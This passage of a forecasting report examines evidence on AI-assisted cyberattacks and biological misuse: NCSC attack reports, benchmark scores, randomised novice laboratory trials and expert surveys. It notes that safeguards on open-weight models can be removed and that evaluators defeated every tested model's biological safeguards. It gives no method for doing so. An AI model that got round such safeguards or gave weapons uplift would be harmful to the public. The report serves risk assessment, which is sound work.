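Real attacks seem to have lagged behind the tests. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been fixing weaknesses at record rates but that no comparable rise in attacks had followed. Officials still had not seen such a rise when the NCSC launched its annual report on 3 November, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

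Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that people using AI agents had attacked organisations in several sectors. The agents worked faster than human attackers, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. But none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and the NCSC said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

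A large store of known patterns would produce this result when an attacker can apply it cheaply to many targets. Many of the attackers used cheap open models, which are months behind the best models, so the result does not show that the best models are limited to known weaknesses. The agents were also easy to detect, which fits Irregular's finding that Astra was no better than Sol at avoiding detection.

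A forecasting question about attacks should allow several months for reports to arrive. An official count on 3 November would have missed a rise that, according to the same agency, had begun in September. The question should also define how much AI involvement an attack needs to qualify. The headline forecast in NCSC's *Cyber chief*, that the UK faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, can't be scored without such a definition.

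### A forecast for mid-2027

The next important change may be wider access to existing capabilities. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, so a forecaster could ask when such models will match GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy.

The question is whether an open-weight model released by 30 June 2027 will solve Zero Energy in at least half of its runs, with a minimum of ten runs. The answer will come from results AISI publishes by 30 September 2027, from tests with the same network, goal and token limit as in its December 2026 report. If AISI publishes no such test of an open-weight model by that date, the question is void.

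KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that open-weight models are four to six months behind the best models, and that the NCSC expects them to reach comparable cyber capability during 2027. Adding four to six months to Astra's release in September 2026 gives January to March 2027. But Astra was about three months ahead of trend on Epoch's general index, so matching it may take longer than usual. Another three months gives April to June, just before the deadline. A reasonable starting probability is about 65%, though this is a judgement, not a calculation.

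**Main uncertainties.**

- The usual lag may not apply to long attacks. Small models that did well on ARC Prize's earlier puzzles still failed at its interactive games, and an open-weight model could likewise match Astra on short tasks but not on Zero Energy.
- If one missing ability explains the difference between Sol and Astra, the date depends on when other developers reproduce it. They could do so within weeks or take much longer than the trend suggests.
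- AISI has published a technical report on Zero Energy. A model trained after December 2026 may have read it, which would make success easier and turn a test of new attacks partly into a test of recall.
- A model could pass and still fail against a network with active defenders. The flat scores for avoiding detection give no trend from which to forecast that ability, so it needs a separate question once AISI has results from the defended ranges it is developing.

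## A worked assessment for biological misuse

Biological misuse is harder to forecast than cyberattacks. Testing a cyberattack on a simulated network takes hours or days, while a biology experiment can take weeks, and much of the skill it requires is tacit. But models have outperformed specialists on written tests about laboratory problems, and a forecaster has to judge how much that ability would help someone carry out the laboratory work.

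### Tacit knowledge in weapons programmes

The argument that know-how limits weapons programmes is best known from the history of nuclear weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, used historical records and designers' recollections to argue that building a bomb depends on knowledge that people pass on in person. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, a later generation would partly have to reinvent the weapon, even if it had the documents.

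An article in The Independent describes how badly physicists misjudged the difficulty of building the atomic bomb during the Second World War. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

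Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made a similar case about biological weapons in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), based partly on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. Living organisms are sensitive to how people handle them, so written instructions leave out a lot. She also stressed that a programme makes progress only if its members share what they learn, which secrecy makes difficult. Money and equipment therefore did not guarantee success.

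This history covers only a few programmes, and none of them had AI models to consult. It also concerns several kinds of knowledge that a model might supply to different degrees. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, distinguish three:

- Weak tacit knowledge is judgement that experts could write down but usually don't. A model can supply it once somebody has recorded it.
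- Somatic tacit knowledge is physical skill, such as a steady hand. A model can describe the movement, but the person still has to practise.
- Communal tacit knowledge is spread across a team. This is closest to what Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found secret programmes struggled to build.

Jia and her co-authors at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio argue that people exaggerate the barrier by treating all laboratory skills as equally hard to learn. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while diagnosing an entirely new kind of failure takes years of experience. They also note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022. But most of those students had teachers and working equipment, so the figure is weak evidence of how a beginner would manage alone.

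Models that accept photographs might replace some of the teacher's help, because a beginner could show the model a problem instead of describing it. In one early attempt, researchers at Los Alamos tried a version of ChatGPT that used video and sound, and its instructions to volunteers often included pressing a red button that the equipment didn't have. Later models are much better at interpreting images, at least in tests.

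### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio and its collaborators published the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025 to measure practical knowledge that textbooks often leave out. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which cover laboratory methods and experiments that have gone wrong but exclude explicitly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the full test has 279 questions, of which 172 require an image. Some developers report scores on only the other 107, so a forecaster should check which version a score refers to.

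Each question gives between four and ten statements, and the person or model has to identify all the true ones. Guessing is therefore nearly useless, and, as with long tasks, a modest improvement in the underlying skill can raise the score a lot. Someone who judges each of seven statements correctly 80% of the time gets the whole question right only 21% of the time. At 90% per statement, the figure is 48%.

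In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of the expert virologists, even on questions from the experts' own specialities. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues.

Other tests have produced similar results. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that every leading model the institute tested was better than experts at troubleshooting experiments. The best model scored almost 90% higher than the experts, whose average was 44% in biology. In mid-2025, models also outperformed experts for the first time on questions with photographs of problems a beginner might meet.

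According to METR (2026), models outperformed experts on most biology benchmarks by February 2026. Developers can therefore no longer cite below-expert scores as evidence that a model is safe. Even higher scores would add little evidence about the risk, because the benchmarks do not measure what a person can achieve with the model's help.

### What experts expected

Experts did not expect models to reach this level so soon. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records. Most participants thought that no model would match the best of five teams of virologists on the test until after 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.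 The institute and SecureBio found that o3 had already matched that team by April 2025.

The participants also estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, and it rose to 1.5% when they assumed that a model matched the top team in early 2026.

It would be a mistake to conclude that the risk is now 1.5%. The two figures show how unlikely the experts thought the result was. If *p* is the probability that a model would match the top team by early 2026, and *r* is the risk if none did, then a consistent forecaster's overall estimate must satisfy

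0.3% = *p* × 1.5% + (1 − *p*) × *r*.

Since *r* cannot be negative, *p* can be at most 20%. This treats the medians as one person's views, which is only approximately right. Someone surprised by such a result can raise their estimate of the risk, or decide that the test was a poorer guide to risk than they had thought.

A later survey suggests that many experts would choose the second option. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the answers of 77 people questioned after o3's result. The median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%. The comparison is rough because the groups were different and the later question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, but the estimates show no sign of a fivefold increase.

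### Novices in the laboratory

A randomised trial can directly measure how much AI helps. Researchers give one group of novices access to AI models and the internet, give another group only the internet, and compare their results.

The first small trial took place at Los Alamos. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a harmless three-day task. Three of the five with ChatGPT o1 completed it at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, four of the five in the AI group had succeeded. The paper reports three of five for the other group, but its results for the separate attempts add up to two.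 Staff also helped people who got stuck, so the results are a poor guide to what anyone could do alone.

The nonprofit Active Site ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people, mostly undergraduates, were recruited for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Participants worked alone on tasks that model the making of a virus, using a harmless substitute. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with some of their safeguards switched off. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. The 95% intervals in the table are calculated from the published counts.

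| | AI and internet (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (2.0% to 12.6%) | 6.6% (2.8% to 14.5%) |
| Completed the task of growing cells | 68.8% (58% to 78%) | 55.3% (44% to 66%) |

Only nine people completed all three tasks, four of them with AI. The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced success by about three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result is good evidence against a very large effect, but it does not show that AI made no difference.

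More detailed measures favoured the AI group. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. People with AI also successfully grew cells about six days sooner. Using a statistical model that combined all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

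The results also support both sides of the debate about tacit knowledge. More than half of the internet group learned to keep cells alive without a teacher, as Jia and colleagues would expect. But very few people in either group completed the whole sequence, which supports the view that a weapons programme needs more than a set of basic skills.

The UK AI Security Institute reports that AI appeared more helpful in its own laboratory studies. Novices with a model succeeded at hard tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed, whereas heavier use did not predict success in Active Site's trial. The institute has not published completion rates for its studies, so they cannot be compared with that trial.

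### Why the two kinds of test disagree

AI helped novices far more on paper. In the UK AI Security Institute's study, non-experts' odds of writing a workable laboratory plan were 4.7 times as high with AI as with the internet alone (interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% could write one without AI, about 54% could with AI. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices written and computer-based biology problems, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They did better than experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. Only some participants were randomly assigned, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

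These tests mostly require someone to recognise a fault in a description. The person who wrote the question has already noticed that something is wrong, selected the relevant facts and put them in technical language. A novice in a laboratory has to do all of this before a model can help, then carry out its advice correctly. Suppose a novice notices a problem 60% of the time, describes it well enough 60% of the time and carries out the advice correctly 60% of the time, while the model's advice is right 90% of the time. The problem gets fixed in

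0.6 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 19% of cases.

A perfect model would raise this only to 22%. If the novice noticed problems 90% of the time, perhaps because the model regularly asked for photographs, the figure would be 29% even with the original model. A test score measures only the model's part of the chain, which may not be the part that limits the result.

Several findings fit this explanation. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows how to do something. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so even on written problems, people don't get the full benefit of a model's ability.

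But the models' own advice was also a weak point. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the conversations and laboratory notebooks from Active Site's trial. One core task was to assemble pieces of DNA. Participants first had to choose the right components and method, which they could do entirely on a computer. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but many had requested several components and then used the wrong ones.

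| Stage of the assembly task | People in the AI group | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Entered the trial | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right components | 33 | 55% |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 88% |
| Succeeded | 12 | 41% |

In the original count, 12 of the 56 people who chose correctly (21%) went on to succeed, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle. In the new count, 41% did. If good advice had led all 60 people to choose correctly and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at the practical work.

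Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. Some of what looked like a lack of tacit knowledge was therefore ordinary error that newer models can avoid. The study comes from the research organisation RAND and from SecureBio, which has argued publicly that the tacit barrier is overrated. An independent group should classify the notebooks again, but the basic finding that many people used the wrong components is hard to dismiss.

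### Setting safeguards before the evidence is clear

Developers have added safeguards without waiting for laboratory trials to show that their models are dangerous. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies did this for new models in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out meaningful help to novices who wanted to develop biological weapons. Anthropic, one of these companies, ran trials that tested planning but not laboratory work. Claude Opus 4 noticeably improved novices' plans for acquiring such weapons, which contributed to the company's decision to apply a stricter safety standard.

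Developers have little time to wait for trial results. METR points out that a company usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, while Active Site's trial took eight weeks, and more than a year to organise. Four leading models came out during the trial. Safeguards also take months to build, so a developer that waited for a clear result before starting would be late. METR suggests running large trials about twice a year to check the results of faster tests. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, less than one leading biology benchmark cost.

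The forecasts can be used to roughly weigh the benefit of safeguards against their drawbacks. The median expert put the yearly risk of a major epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a particular live virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% with protections against misuse of the models and a legal duty for DNA suppliers to screen orders. If such an epidemic kills at least 100,000 people, reducing the risk by 0.85 percentage points prevents at least 850 deaths a year on average. If there were only a 10% chance that models had this ability, the measures would prevent an average of at least 85 deaths a year. Developers cannot achieve all of this reduction themselves, because screening orders depends on governments and suppliers.

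The safeguards are also imperfect. Nearly 90% of participants in Zhang and colleagues' study reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models. The UK AI Security Institute has found a way around the safeguards of every system it has tested, although this is becoming harder. Its experts needed ten minutes to defeat the biological safeguards of one model, and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Safeguards are much less effective on open-weight models. The institute estimates that open-weight models are four to eight months behind the best closed models, so safeguards on closed models may only delay access.

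### The observation that would change the forecast most

A repeat of Active Site's trial with late-2026 models would be more informative than any new test score. Before the first trial's results came out, the median participant in Parry and colleagues' survey expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Virologists expected 30% and 40%, and were the least accurate. After seeing the results, participants lowered their median estimate of the outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.2%. Based on their answers, that median would rise to 0.7% if a new trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without.

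They did not expect such a result soon. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. These forecasts now look low, because participants made them before the reanalysis of the notebooks. If better advice doubled success at assembling DNA and changed nothing else, the share of people completing all three tasks would rise from 5% to about 10% straight away, assuming success on each task is independent.

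A forecaster could therefore ask whether completion will be at least 15 percentage points higher with AI than without in a new randomised trial. The trial would need to use the same core tasks, include at least 150 novices, test models released after August 2026 and publish its results by the end of 2027. If no such trial appears, the question is void. If about 7% of the internet group succeeded, the AI group would have to reach 22%, which is more than twice what better advice on one task seems likely to produce. A reasonable starting probability is 25%, but this is a judgement and much less certain than the cyber forecast because only one large trial exists. A new trial of the same size would have roughly a three in four chance of distinguishing a true 15-point difference from random variation.

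Even a clear result would apply only to novices who do the work by hand. METR notes that testing whether AI helps expert teams develop something new will be much harder, although experts start with much of the tacit knowledge that novices lack.

Automation could also reduce the need for manual skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments and operate the equipment. People still had to build the laboratory, prepare its supplies and deal with some breakdowns, and its demonstrations did not involve living cells. Nobody has shown that a novice could use such a laboratory to do dangerous work. If a trial found that novices could complete the core tasks this way, Active Site's low completion rates would no longer be a useful starting point for forecasts about people with access to such a laboratory.
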